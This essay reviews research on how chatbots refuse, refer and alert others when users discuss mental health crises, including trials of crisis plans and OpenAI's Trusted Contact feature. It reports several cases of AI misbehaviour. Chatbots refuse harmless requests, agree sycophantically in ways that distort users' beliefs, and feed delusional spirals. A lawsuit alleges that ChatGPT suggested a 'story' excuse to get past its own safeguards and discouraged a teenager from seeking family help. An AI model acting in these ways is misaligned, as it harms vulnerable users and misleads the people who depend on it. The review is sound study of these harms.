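In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked people about being refused by a chatbot. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 Americans who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Of those surveyed, they then interviewed six users and ten professionals. Because only 13 of the 32 users had been refused while seeking support, the study can show how refusals go wrong but not how often they do.

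Everyone in the survey also read examples of refusals and rated their psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither. Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' 3.64. Both groups together rated the long-term effects (4.07) above the short-term ones (3.49). Because the long-term average is almost exactly neutral, they seem to have expected the harm to fade rather than the refusals to do much good.

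The gap between professionals' and users' ratings means little. It is small compared with the spread of the ratings, and the two groups rated different examples: users got ones that matched their own use of chatbots, while professionals got random ones.

The examples came from news stories and Reddit posts, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge lean towards bad experiences. They also note that people with strong feelings about chatbots may have been more likely to volunteer. But the ratings were still close to neutral, so if the examples were worse than usual, ordinary refusals may be somewhat better than the ratings indicate.

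### What users expect and what sets off a refusal

How much a refusal hurts depends partly on what the user thinks the chatbot is. One man had read newspaper articles about people who befriended chatbots and had heard from everyone he knew about their wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. When it refused to discuss something, he was furious, because he thought a friend should talk to him about anything. Another user thought of the chatbot as a machine but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't take their side in an online argument.

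The professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits early on, as therapists do. One of them tells all her patients that she must act if something they say makes her seriously worried that they will kill themselves. Another suggested a warning like the label on a medicine, listing signs that the chatbot has started to do harm. Explaining limits early has little downside. It might make some users hold back, but they have less to fear from a refusal than from a call to the police.

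Chatbots sometimes refuse when there is no danger. One man told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, whereas he could have had a couple when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He hadn't asked for medical advice, and he began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. Another user was exploring the ritual use of a prayer when ChatGPT said it could not break curses.

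Users and professionals both wanted the chatbot to ask a question before refusing. One professional said that if someone asked where to find methamphetamine, she would ask what they hoped to get from it. She might learn, without telling them where to buy drugs, that a landlord had offered to forgive the rent in exchange for the drug and that they needed help with housing.

When a request is ambiguous, it makes sense for an AI to ask a question, mainly to find out what the person needs. A reassuring answer should not be enough to obtain dangerous information, because people would quickly learn what to say.

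### How to word a refusal

The users distinguished hard refusals, such as a plain statement that the chatbot can't help, from soft refusals, which steer the conversation elsewhere. Hard refusals made some users feel ashamed, as if they had done something wrong. One professional thought a depressed person would probably conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

Soft refusals are not necessarily better. One woman who used ChatGPT heavily came to prefer hard refusals because she at least knew that something she said had triggered a rule. Soft refusals mixed stock phrases into replies that seemed to continue the conversation, so she could no longer tell which parts to trust. She is only one user, and she thought newcomers might find soft refusals gentler. Still, her complaint is a reason for a chatbot to say when it is holding something back.

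Several users wanted the chatbot to blame its own limits instead of them. One praised Replika, a companion chatbot, for apologising that it was still learning how to talk about a topic. This apology is kind, but it is untrue if the company has decided that its chatbot should never discuss the topic. There is some evidence that users prefer the truth. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support, and on the whole they ranked honesty above warmth. A chatbot can be honest without blaming the user by saying that it has a rule against giving this information and that the user did nothing wrong by asking.

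Ni and Yang propose a staged alternative, the Compassionate Completion Standard, to prevent "abrupt refusal secondary harm". The chatbot explains its limits before any crisis. When a risky topic comes up, it slows down and acknowledges the user's feelings. It then says plainly that a safety rule restricts the topic and asks how the user feels about that. Next it offers two to four safe options, such as a calming exercise, help writing to someone the user trusts, or planning a helpline call. It takes responsibility for the restriction, helps the user prepare for the next step, checks that the plan suits them, and explains how to resume the conversation later.

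Ni and Yang borrowed these steps from motivational interviewing and from how therapists repair a strained relationship with a patient. They present the standard as a hypothesis and have no data on whether users fare better with it. They call for randomised trials, which should also test whether the extra steps prolong a dangerous conversation. Ni declares an interest as the founder of a company that explores human-AI interaction.

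Parts of the proposal, such as explaining the rule and offering a choice, take little effort and are hard to object to. But the whole sequence is long, and someone who asked one question may not want to go through it. Some of the sample wording is also a problem.

A chatbot that talks about what is "safe for both of us" implies that it is in danger too. This could deepen the user's attachment, which makes a refusal hurt.

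### Getting people to use a referral

Many refusals end with advice to call a crisis line or see a professional. The man who was furious with ChatGPT later thought it had been right to send him for help, though he said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Others found the advice useless. The man who mentioned his drink felt "infantilized" because he already knew that doctors exist. The woman who preferred hard refusals avoided the 988 crisis line because she feared for her privacy and thought the police might come.

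The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues helps explain why such advice often doesn't help. Most of their participants were already receiving clinical care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people. Telling them that professionals are available doesn't address that worry. They did seem open to referrals, since the response they ranked highest was to acknowledge what they had said and then show resources.

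In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used AI in a mental health crisis, one person was frustrated that the chatbot mostly told them to call a helpline, and went to sleep. Sixteen percent of respondents also went to sleep. This may have been a good result for some of them, because a crisis can pass overnight, but a company that counted only helpline calls would record them all as failures.

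Researchers have run randomised trials of how to make a referral. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports one on Koko, an anonymous app where users help each other think differently about stressful situations. Software flagged 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators reviewing uncertain cases. All saw a list of crisis services. Half then continued as usual, while the app asked the other half how likely they were to use the services.

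Only 22% of those asked said "very likely". The app showed the rest a menu of reasons for not calling. The most common were that they just wanted to chat (53%), that they didn't want anyone to call the police (43%), and that their thoughts were too intense (31%). Tapping a reason brought up a short reply. People who feared the police, for example, learned that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

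Some hours later, 48.9% of those who received this intervention said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others. But these figures cover only the 41% of users who answered the follow-up questions. If everyone who didn't answer had used no service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person using a service for every 23 flagged.

This is a promising result for a few automated messages, though it relies on what people said they had done, and one of the researchers had co-founded Koko. The trial also didn't measure whether the people who called felt better, and we can't tell from it which part of the intervention worked. The comparison group never had to say how likely they were to call, and that question alone may have made some people reconsider.

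A Dutch trial suggests that the tailored replies may not be the important part. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, 2024) recruited people who had scored as severe on an online test for suicidal thoughts and said they were not very likely to contact the helpline. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. Half then read a message about that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, while the other half read general advice.

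Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who got the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who got the general advice. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Both trials' results make sense if most of the effect comes from answering a question, because everyone in the Dutch trial answered one and only half of the Koko users did.

However, the trials also differ in other ways. The Dutch researchers counted only immediate clicks, so they missed anyone who called the next day. People who read the tailored message rated their likelihood of making contact later 0.22 points higher on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence, since many people who intend to call never do.

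Dutch participants most often said that their problems weren't serious enough. Koko's users gave a similar reason in an earlier survey, but Jaroszewski and colleagues left it off the menu of reasons because the app couldn't check whether a user was wrong about being safe. A language model could at least ask a few more questions before answering.

Another approach is to offer some help on the spot. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, note that many social media platforms automatically show hotlines to people who search for or post about suicide, although little research has examined whether young people use them. They ran a randomised trial of a single-session intervention built into social media. In France, Morgiève, Manon and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal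 Ideation*, have designed a trial that compares contact with a professional over social media with a list of resources. It should help show how much less a list helps than contact with a person.

People often don't follow up on a referral, even from a trained person. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of 24 studies, includes an American study of crisis line callers. Of the suicidal or distressed callers who were referred to mental health care, 44% used it. A chatbot is unlikely to do much better by repeating a phone number.

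The trials support asking what stands in the way, which chatbots almost never do now. They give less support to any particular answer. A professional in Tang's study suggested another simple question, whether the person would rather call or text. Choosing reminds people that the decision is theirs, and it may get them thinking about how they would make contact.

### When the user says no

Chatbots differ widely in whether they keep recommending outside help after a user declines it. In the scripted conversations that Nepal and colleagues ran, Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten refusals.

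When a simulated user said they would rather keep talking to it, Claude Opus 5 answered that it was there and wasn't going anywhere. It also asked about the user's safety, which is good, but it stopped suggesting outside help. Across 17 chatbots, those that stopped suggesting outside help sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80). Someone who already finds it hard to talk to people may take that offer of support as a reason not to try.

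By contrast, Gemini 3.7 Flash had repeatedly recommended help, but after the user changed the subject, it asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies. Repeating a recommendation is also likely to provoke reactance. A human helper would more likely accept the refusal for now, ask about the danger, and come back to the subject later.

A first refusal isn't always final. In the Koko trial, among people who had said they were unlikely to use a crisis service, 43% of those who answered the follow-up reported using one. They had seen the menu of reasons, so we can't tell how many would have used a service without it. But a chatbot that never raises the subject again would miss the chance to help people who might still change their minds.

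The seriousness of the danger should also affect how long a chatbot keeps recommending help. The chatbots persisted through only 1.26 more refusals when the user expressed an intention to act than when the user passively wished to be dead. Persistence differed much more from one chatbot to another.

Users' own preferences are harder to interpret. Varadarajan and colleagues found that people with more severe problems were less keen on crisis escalation. Perhaps they knew from experience how badly it can go. But suicidal people also tend to reject help because of how they feel, which psychologists call help negation. The first explanation would be a reason to follow their preference and the second a reason to discount it, but the survey can't separate the two. In either case, asking for the person's reasons gives a chatbot more information than repeating itself or going quiet.

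### Laws on referrals and reminders

California's law on crisis referrals by companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and requires companies to report on how they make these referrals. Tang and colleagues worry that such laws reward standard replies that are easy to defend in court, including the generic referrals that some of their participants found dismissive.

The law probably changes little about the first reply, since all 17 chatbots in the scripted conversations already made a referral. Nepal and colleagues point out that current laws don't specify what should happen when a user declines the referral. A company could show a phone number, continue a harmful conversation and still comply.

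If a company knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires its chatbot to remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. New York requires reminders that the chatbot isn't human for users of any age.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users a chatbot isn't human can backfire. In The Independent's *One of the key ways that we protect people from AI* (2026), Laestadius says that an isolated person may feel even more alone when told that their one source of support isn't human. Campos-Castillo adds that people often confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge or tease them. If so, they already know they're talking to a machine, and a reminder is unlikely to weaken their attachment.

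William Agnew, Jared Moore and two colleagues, who study chatbots and delusions, take almost the opposite view. In their policy brief, *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, they recommend that chatbots state clearly that they are not sentient. Most of the people they studied who had developed delusions with a chatbot believed it was sentient.

Both sides could be right, because they are describing different people. A lonely user who knows that the chatbot is a program doesn't need reminding, but one who thinks it has become conscious might. Timed reminders go to both, and one may appear while someone is describing suicidal thoughts. It would make more sense for the chatbot to answer truthfully whenever a user asks about its nature or seems to misunderstand it. This may not persuade someone who already has a delusion, and neither side has a trial to settle that question.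 Laestadius wants to find out when reminders help and when to pause them, not to abolish them.

### When a chatbot agrees too much

A chatbot can fail people by giving them what they ask for as well as by refusing, so complaints about refusals are not enough to show that chatbots should refuse less.

The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes a study, published by Anthropic in early 2026, of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could weaken a user's ability to form accurate beliefs, make their own value judgments, or act on their own values. Suppose someone in a difficult relationship asks whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude says yes after hearing one side, it may distort the user's picture of the partner. If it then tells the user to put self-protection ahead of talking things over,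 it may replace the user's priorities with its own. If it writes an angry message that the user sends word for word, the user has done something they might not have done alone.

Severe cases were rare. The researchers found serious potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. These figures measure potential effects, and the researchers usually couldn't see whether those effects occurred.

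Users mostly asked to be treated this way. They wanted to know what to do, asked Claude to write things for them, and accepted the answers without objection. One extreme example was the question "should I shower or eat first?" Claude went along with these users when it could have asked what they thought, though it didn't push them in any direction.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's value judgments or advice, and some of them said they should have trusted their own intuition. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly.

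This makes the complaints about refusals harder to interpret. If people enjoy some harmful conversations, they may also dislike some refusals that help them. The man who was angry when ChatGPT sent him for help later wished he had listened earlier. A company that chose between refusing and agreeing by counting approving clicks would agree too often. Training can create the same bias. Companies train their chatbots with preference models, which score possible replies. Anthropic found that even a preference model meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the disempowering answer when a better one was available.

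The worst cases develop over many messages. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes a study by Jared Moore and colleagues of 19 people's chat transcripts. Typically, the user raised a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea, and the chatbot responded enthusiastically. It explained away contrary evidence, sometimes helped elaborate the idea, and offered affection and constant attention. It rarely objected, though a friend or therapist probably would have at some point. Some of these people lost relationships or careers, and one died by suicide.

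All 19 had reported psychological harm, so the study can't show how often such spirals happen. It also can't show that the chatbots caused the delusions, since some of these people might have become ill anyway. It does show that the chatbots kept agreeing when agreement was dangerous, and developers can change that whatever caused the delusions. Varadarajan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger survey. Participants who had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported more AI behaviour that facilitated harm, and more reliance on AI, than other participants did, though the two groups reported fairly similar benefits.

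### Referrals in the Raine case

A chatbot can make referrals and still fail in this way. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their teenage son, Adam. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly gave him crisis line information, but also went on discussing suicide with him and provided information that he used. It alleges that he got around the safeguards by saying he was writing a story, an excuse ChatGPT had suggested, and that ChatGPT discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might have noticed.

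OpenAI denies responsibility and, The Decoder reports, argues that he deliberately bypassed its safety filters. The company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

These are claims in a lawsuit, and a court may find otherwise. But ChatGPT could have made over 100 referrals and also given the harmful replies that the parents describe. If it did, the number of referrals is a poor measure of how safe the conversation was. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so a test that checks only for a referral in the first reply would miss this kind of failure.

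The case also shows the limits of asking users what they mean. Asking why someone wants information can help a chatbot understand them, but if it has just withheld that information for the person's safety, it shouldn't provide it because they say "it's for a story".

### Staying in the conversation

A chatbot can refuse a request and still keep talking to the person who made it. This mostly resolves the conflict between complaints about abrupt refusals, which seem to support more continuity, and the Raine complaint and the delusional spirals, which seem to support less. For example, if a woman with anorexia asks for a plan to lose weight quickly, the chatbot can decline, tell her why, and then ask how her day has been and what made her want the plan tonight. She can keep talking to the chatbot, but it should still refuse to write the plan forty messages later.

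One user in Tang's study suggested something close to this, a "listening mode" in which people could keep writing but the chatbot would no longer respond in its usual voice. A professional wanted chatbots to check later whether the person had called anyone, hoping that users wouldn't want to disappoint a system they had a relationship with. The check is sensible and would give a company some of the follow-up it now lacks. Using the relationship to influence users is more doubtful, because it depends on the kind of attachment that can leave people relying on a chatbot instead of other people.

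Ending the conversation is much harder to justify when someone may be in danger, because a chatbot can't repair the relationship after it does so. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations, but told them not to use it when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. That exception fits the little evidence we have.

A delusional spiral is the hardest case for this approach, because the conversation may be what is making the person worse. Refusing to elaborate the user's theory is clearly right, but hours of sympathetic talk about other things could still keep someone up all night and away from their family, so the chatbot has a better reason to suggest stopping for the day. It should make the suggestion openly, explain its concern, and make clear that the user can come back, so that a break doesn't feel like a punishment.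 No trial has tested whether people in this state would take the suggestion.

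## Alerting other people, with and without advance consent

When a user turns down every referral, nobody else learns about the crisis unless the company tells them. Sophie Rottenberg's death is a strong argument for alerting someone. In the autumn of 2024 she was between jobs, anxious and sleeping badly, which her parents attributed to job hunting. By Thanksgiving she was using the word depression. She died by suicide the following February. According to NPR, her best friend later searched her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry.

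ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to Laura Reiley's daughter, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. A short message to her parents, her friend or her therapist might have started the conversation she was avoiding.

We can't know whether it would have saved her. We also know about her conversations only because she died. The news doesn't cover people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, feel better, and would have been horrified if their mothers had found out. To judge alerts fairly, we would need to know what happens after them in both kinds of case, and there is almost no evidence on this. The closest clinical evidence is about people who decide while they are well what others should do in a crisis.

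### Deciding before the crisis

In an *advance directive*, a person gives instructions while well for their treatment in a later crisis. A man with bipolar disorder might write down which drug worked last time, which one made him unbearably restless, and that his sister should speak for him. The *CRIMSON* protocol (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2010) describes a *joint crisis plan*, a similar document that the patient writes with the clinical team and an independent facilitator. According to *Psychiatric advance directives facilitated by peer workers among people with mental illness*, a directive is a legal document, while a joint plan relies more on the team having agreed to it.

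A crisis card is simpler. According to *Preventing compulsory admission to psychiatric inpatient care through psycho-education*, it can list people the patient knows and trusts, current medication, and treatments that have helped or failed.

Some people want to go further and commit in advance to treatment they may later refuse, in what is called a "Ulysses contract". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens and ordered them not to untie him however much he begged. Similarly, a woman who has twice spent her savings while manic might tell her doctors to admit her the next time she stops sleeping and starts shopping, even if she objects. Dutch law provides for such contracts.

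Admitting her would still override what she says at the time, but her doctors would be relying on consent she has already given, which is a stronger justification than a guess that she will thank them later. The main objection is that people can change their minds for good reasons. She may have since found, for example, that a week at her brother's house works better than hospital. The usual answer is that the contract applies only if she has lost the capacity to decide, so she can still change her mind while she is well. But somebody then has to assess her capacity during the crisis, which a chatbot is badly placed to do.

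### Trials of crisis plans

The trials tested ordinary plans, not self-binding ones. Researchers hoped planning would reduce involuntary admissions by helping patients and staff act earlier and agree on what to do.

Joint crisis plans cover early warning signs of relapse and the treatment the patient prefers. The first results were encouraging. In a 2004 English trial of 160 people, Claire Henderson and colleagues found that 13% of those offered a plan had a compulsory admission over 15 months, compared with 27% of those who were not offered one.

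CRIMSON was a much larger attempt to repeat this. According to *Informed, advance refusals of treatment by people with severe mental illness*, it enrolled 569 people with psychotic disorders in four British health trusts. All had been in a psychiatric ward within the past two years, but the researchers excluded current inpatients so that nobody would feel pressured to take part. The main results, published in 2013, were disappointing. Over 18 months, 18% of the patients offered a plan had a compulsory admission, compared with 20% of the others (odds ratio 0.90, confidence interval 0.58 to 1.39).

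A French trial found a clear benefit from psychiatric advance directives. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) studied 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, all of whom had had a compulsory admission within the past year. Half could write a directive with a peer worker, someone trained for the role who had experienced mental illness themselves. They could also nominate a healthcare agent and share the directive with that person and their psychiatrist, according to the trial's protocol, *Psychiatric advance directives for people living with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorders*. Over the next year, 27.0% of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the control group, a difference of about 13 people per 100 (margin of error 4 to 22).

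Two meta-analyses from before the French trial also found fewer compulsory admissions. In 2016, Mark de Jong and colleagues pooled four trials of advance statements and found a relative risk of compulsory admission of 0.77 (confidence interval 0.60 to 0.98). In 2019, Emma Molyneaux and colleagues pooled five trials of crisis planning and found a relative risk of 0.75 (0.61 to 0.93), with no significant effect on voluntary admissions. The analyses overlap heavily, so the second does not independently confirm the first. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* cites a review in which shared decision-making, a broader category than crisis plans, had only a weak association with fewer compulsory admissions across six trials.

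*Advance decision-making in mental health* argues that Henderson's trial and CRIMSON differed mainly in how far clinicians took part. In Henderson's trial, the facilitator was a senior nurse whom most of the local teams knew, and most clinicians visibly joined in. CRIMSON's facilitators were less senior and unknown to the teams, and many clinicians did not engage. This explanation is plausible, because a plan can't change much if the people responding to the crisis never took it seriously, but it was proposed after the results were known. Henderson's trial also had only about 30 compulsory admissions in total, so chance could have exaggerated the effect.

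The results of CRIMSON and the French trial may be compatible. The French directives cut the risk of compulsory admission by about a third. If joint crisis plans did the same for CRIMSON's patients, their rate would fall from 20% to about 13.5%, which is just inside CRIMSON's margin of error. The halving found in Henderson's trial is outside it. So crisis plans probably have a modest benefit, which is easier to detect among people at high risk of compulsory admission, as the French patients were.

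Help with writing the plan may also matter. Tinland, Loubiere and Mougeot (2022) report in *Facilitation of Psychiatric Advance Directives by peer-workers* that facilitators make such plans more effective. This is relevant to chatbots because users fill in ChatGPT's version of an advance directive by themselves.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 7, 2026) announced a feature that lets an adult user choose one person whom OpenAI may notify if the user seems to be in serious danger of suicide.

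The user starts by entering the person's name and email address in the settings and ticking a consent box. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* recommends talking to the person first and suggests what to say, for example that a phone call would be the best way to check in. This is good advice, but OpenAI records only the contact details. The form has no space for what helps, what makes things worse, or whether to call an ambulance, which a peer worker would have discussed with a patient in the French trial.

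The contact then gets an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept. Patients do something similar when they nominate a healthcare agent. If the explanation for CRIMSON's failure is right, getting the contact's agreement first is valuable, because a friend who has agreed to help is more likely to act than one who gets an unexpected message. Still, accepting an invitation takes much less commitment than attending a planning meeting.

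After that, automated systems scan for conversations about suicide that suggest serious danger. Someone writing a crisis plan can list their own warning signs, such as two nights without sleep or not answering friends. ChatGPT users can't add their own signs, so the system may miss a person whose crises don't begin with talk of suicide.

If the system flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify their contact, encourages them to reach out to the contact themselves, and suggests how to begin. OpenAI promises in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that no human review or alert will happen without this warning. Advance directives have no close equivalent, and Trusted Contact may be the better design in this respect, because the user has a chance to reach the contact before OpenAI does. But the steps OpenAI describes don't include a way to respond to the warning, for instance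 by explaining that the conversation was about a character in a novel. A warning might also make some people go quiet or act sooner, though nobody seems to have measured either effect.

A small team of trained reviewers then reads the conversation, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. An advance directive usually takes effect only when the person can no longer make decisions, but the reviewers judge whether the user is in danger, not whether the user has lost that capacity. Trusted Contact could therefore alert the friend of someone who is thinking clearly and no longer wants the friend to know. This is less troubling than it would be in a hospital, since a phone call from a friend restricts the person far less than an admission. An hour is also a long time in an emergency, and OpenAI tells users that the feature is not an emergency service.

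If the reviewers are worried, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It explains that the user discussed suicide in a way that may be serious, asks the contact to check in, and gives advice on having the conversation. It includes nothing from the chat, so the contact learns less than the reader of a crisis card would. A friend who receives it can't tell whether the danger is tonight or has been vaguely present for months. The message recommends calling emergency services if the contact is concerned about immediate safety. A frightened friend may well do so, and the alert could then lead to the kind of involuntary admission that did harm in Allegheny County.

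Trusted Contact users can remove their contact at any time, including during a crisis. OpenAI then sends the contact a brief notice, so a friend who gets one at three in the morning might guess that something is wrong.

OpenAI's announcement and help pages have no figures on how many people have named a contact, how many alerts reviewers have sent, or what happened after those alerts. Uptake may be low. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, also warned that setting up the feature may be challenging for someone in crisis. A user who sets it up must then wait for the contact to accept. People who name a contact in advance are probably more willing than average to let a friend know they are struggling. Rottenberg, who hid her suicidal thoughts from everyone close to her, might not have named anyone.

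### Alerts to parents

Teenagers have less say over whether someone is alerted. A parent and a teenager can link their accounts if both agree, and safety notifications are then on by default (OpenAI, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*). Reviewers check each case, and parents can't read the conversations. Teenagers can unlink their accounts at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if they do (Axios, *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work*, 2025). Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified parents if it bans a linked teenager over violence (Moon, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, 2026).

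The teenager agrees to the link, but may do so to please a parent, and doesn't choose who receives the alerts. ChatGPT warns adults before alerting their trusted contact, but the steps OpenAI lists for these notifications don't include warning the teenager first.

OpenAI said in September 2025 that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, and that it preferred this to staying silent. In practice, missed alerts may be the bigger problem. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) describes a test by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families. Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the 450 prompts deserved a crisis resource. Only two prompts produced a parental alert, and neither alert was repeated as the sensitive conversations went on. In a separate test with more than a dozen new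 linked accounts, conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders produced no alerts.

OpenAI disputes the findings. It says much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched, and that linking accounts can take several hours because the company checks the parent's identity. It has committed to sending alerts in under an hour once accounts are linked. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours.

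Two alerts out of 251 isn't a detection rate, because a prompt can warrant a helpline number without warranting a message to a parent. The results of the hour-long conversations are harder to excuse. Common Sense Media thinks the alerts depend partly on an account's history. If so, new accounts are a poor test of how the system treats regular users, but teenagers who have just joined also get less protection.

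Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that ChatGPT told the supposed teenagers it would not tell anybody about their conversations. That was true for those accounts, but if a teenager's parent did get an alert, the promise would be broken, and the teenager would probably have good reason never to confide in a chatbot or that parent again.

### Police and emergency services

OpenAI's policy on notifying the police is narrower than its executives once suggested. In September 2025, *ChatGPT may alert police on suicidal teens* (Knutsson, 2025) quoted Sam Altman as saying it was "very reasonable" to call the authorities about young people who talk seriously about suicide if the company can't reach their parents. OpenAI said that month that it was working on a process for such cases. But *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026), published in April, mentions notifying the police only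 about an imminent and credible risk to other people. For self-harm, it lists crisis resources, encouragement to seek help, and notifications to parents.

The law mostly lets companies decide whether to alert other people. The US Stored Communications Act permits, but does not require, communications providers to give the authorities a user's messages if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. California's and New York's companion chatbot laws require referrals to crisis services but not alerts to relatives. OpenAI says that in Europe it may rely on protecting someone's "vital interests" as its legal basis for handling a trusted contact's data when a life is at risk.

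Police referrals about threats to others give some idea of what happens when a chatbot company calls the police, although they are not made for the user's own good. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September. With 900 million weekly users, that is about one referral for every four million. OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt violent plots, but has not said how many led to an arrest or turned out to be mistaken. It has promised a safety report in early 2027, but has not committed to including those figures.

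In one of the two cases it cited, authorities in Brazil accuse a 36-year-old farmer of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If the danger was real, the referral may have saved a child's life. But the lawyer's complaint would also matter in a suicide case, because someone who can read only half of the conversation will struggle to tell a plan from a story or a cry for help.

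Anthropic makes such reports too. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the company had told the police about a Claude user who had allegedly threatened a shooting at a Florida sheriff's office. Officers went to her home and arrested her.

Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* reports two further objections from critics. Armed officers with little training in calming people down can make a mental health crisis worse, and someone could impersonate another person, type threats into ChatGPT, and get the police sent to that person's door. Both objections apply at least as strongly to suicide as to violence, and with suicide the only safety to weigh against them is the user's own. OpenAI's decision to leave the police out of self-harm cases seems right on present evidence, at least for adults.

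### Crisis lines that send help anyway

A company that never calls the police can still refer users to a service that does. In the United States, counsellors on the 988 line may contact emergency services without a caller's consent if they believe the caller's life is in imminent danger and the two cannot agree on another way to keep the caller safe. By the line's own account, fewer than 2% of contacts involve emergency services, including some where the caller wants the help.

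It happens fairly often, though, among callers in the most danger. In a 2016 study, Madelyn Gould and colleagues collected counsellors' reports on 491 calls to the line's predecessor from people at imminent risk. Counsellors got the caller to cooperate in staying safe on about three-quarters of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation on about a quarter. Because the reports came from the counsellors, they don't show how those callers fared afterwards or whether they called again.

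Crisis lines disagree about whether to call emergency services without the caller's consent. Trans Lifeline, a peer support line for transgender people in North America, does not. Supporters of this policy worry about what the police might do and about losing callers who would otherwise talk. A strong argument on the other side is that a person who has already acted on a suicidal impulse may have minutes to live, and may later be glad that somebody came. Without outcome data from both kinds of line, it is hard to say which policy saves more people.

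Chatbots should describe 988 accurately. If a user asks whether it will send the police, the chatbot should say that it can but seldom does. Chatbots could also mention lines with a different policy on sending police, where they exist, since a frightened user is better off calling one of those than calling nobody.

### Consent, warning and choice of recipient

The crisis plan trials support asking people in advance, although none of them tested an alert from a chatbot. A company acting on this evidence would ask users directly about alerts instead of leaving the choice in a settings menu. It could ask when a user starts to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, or a few days after a crisis, when the user is calmer but still remembers it. The chatbot could then do some of a peer worker's job by asking what the early signs are, who should know, and what that person should do.

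OpenAI should also ask users what they do not want. In CRIMSON, nearly half of the 221 patients who completed a plan refused a particular treatment in advance, while hardly any of their ordinary care plans had recorded a refusal. If a trusted contact knows that the last police visit went terribly and that a drive and a takeaway usually help, they are less likely to call the emergency services straight away. OpenAI could let users write a note like this while they are well and attach it to any alert, to guide the contact without revealing the chat.

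It is harder to decide whether users should be able to limit their own ability to remove a contact. The safer default is to make removal immediate and let users opt in to a 24-hour delay. Users need immediate removal because the contact might be a partner who has become violent. The delay would stop someone from cutting off help at the worst moment. Few people may want it, but those who have been through several crises know better than OpenAI does how they tend to act in one.

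The practice of warning users before an alert is worth keeping and extending to most teenagers. A warning gives them a chance to tell the parent first, which is likely to go better than the parent finding out from a text message. A chatbot should never promise secrecy that the company might break. It can explain the alert rule in a sentence or two when accounts are linked, and again if a teenager asks. Knowing the rule will deter some people from disclosing, but they will be making that choice with accurate information. Teenagers who discover the rule only after a parent has been alerted learn not to trust the chatbot or the parent.

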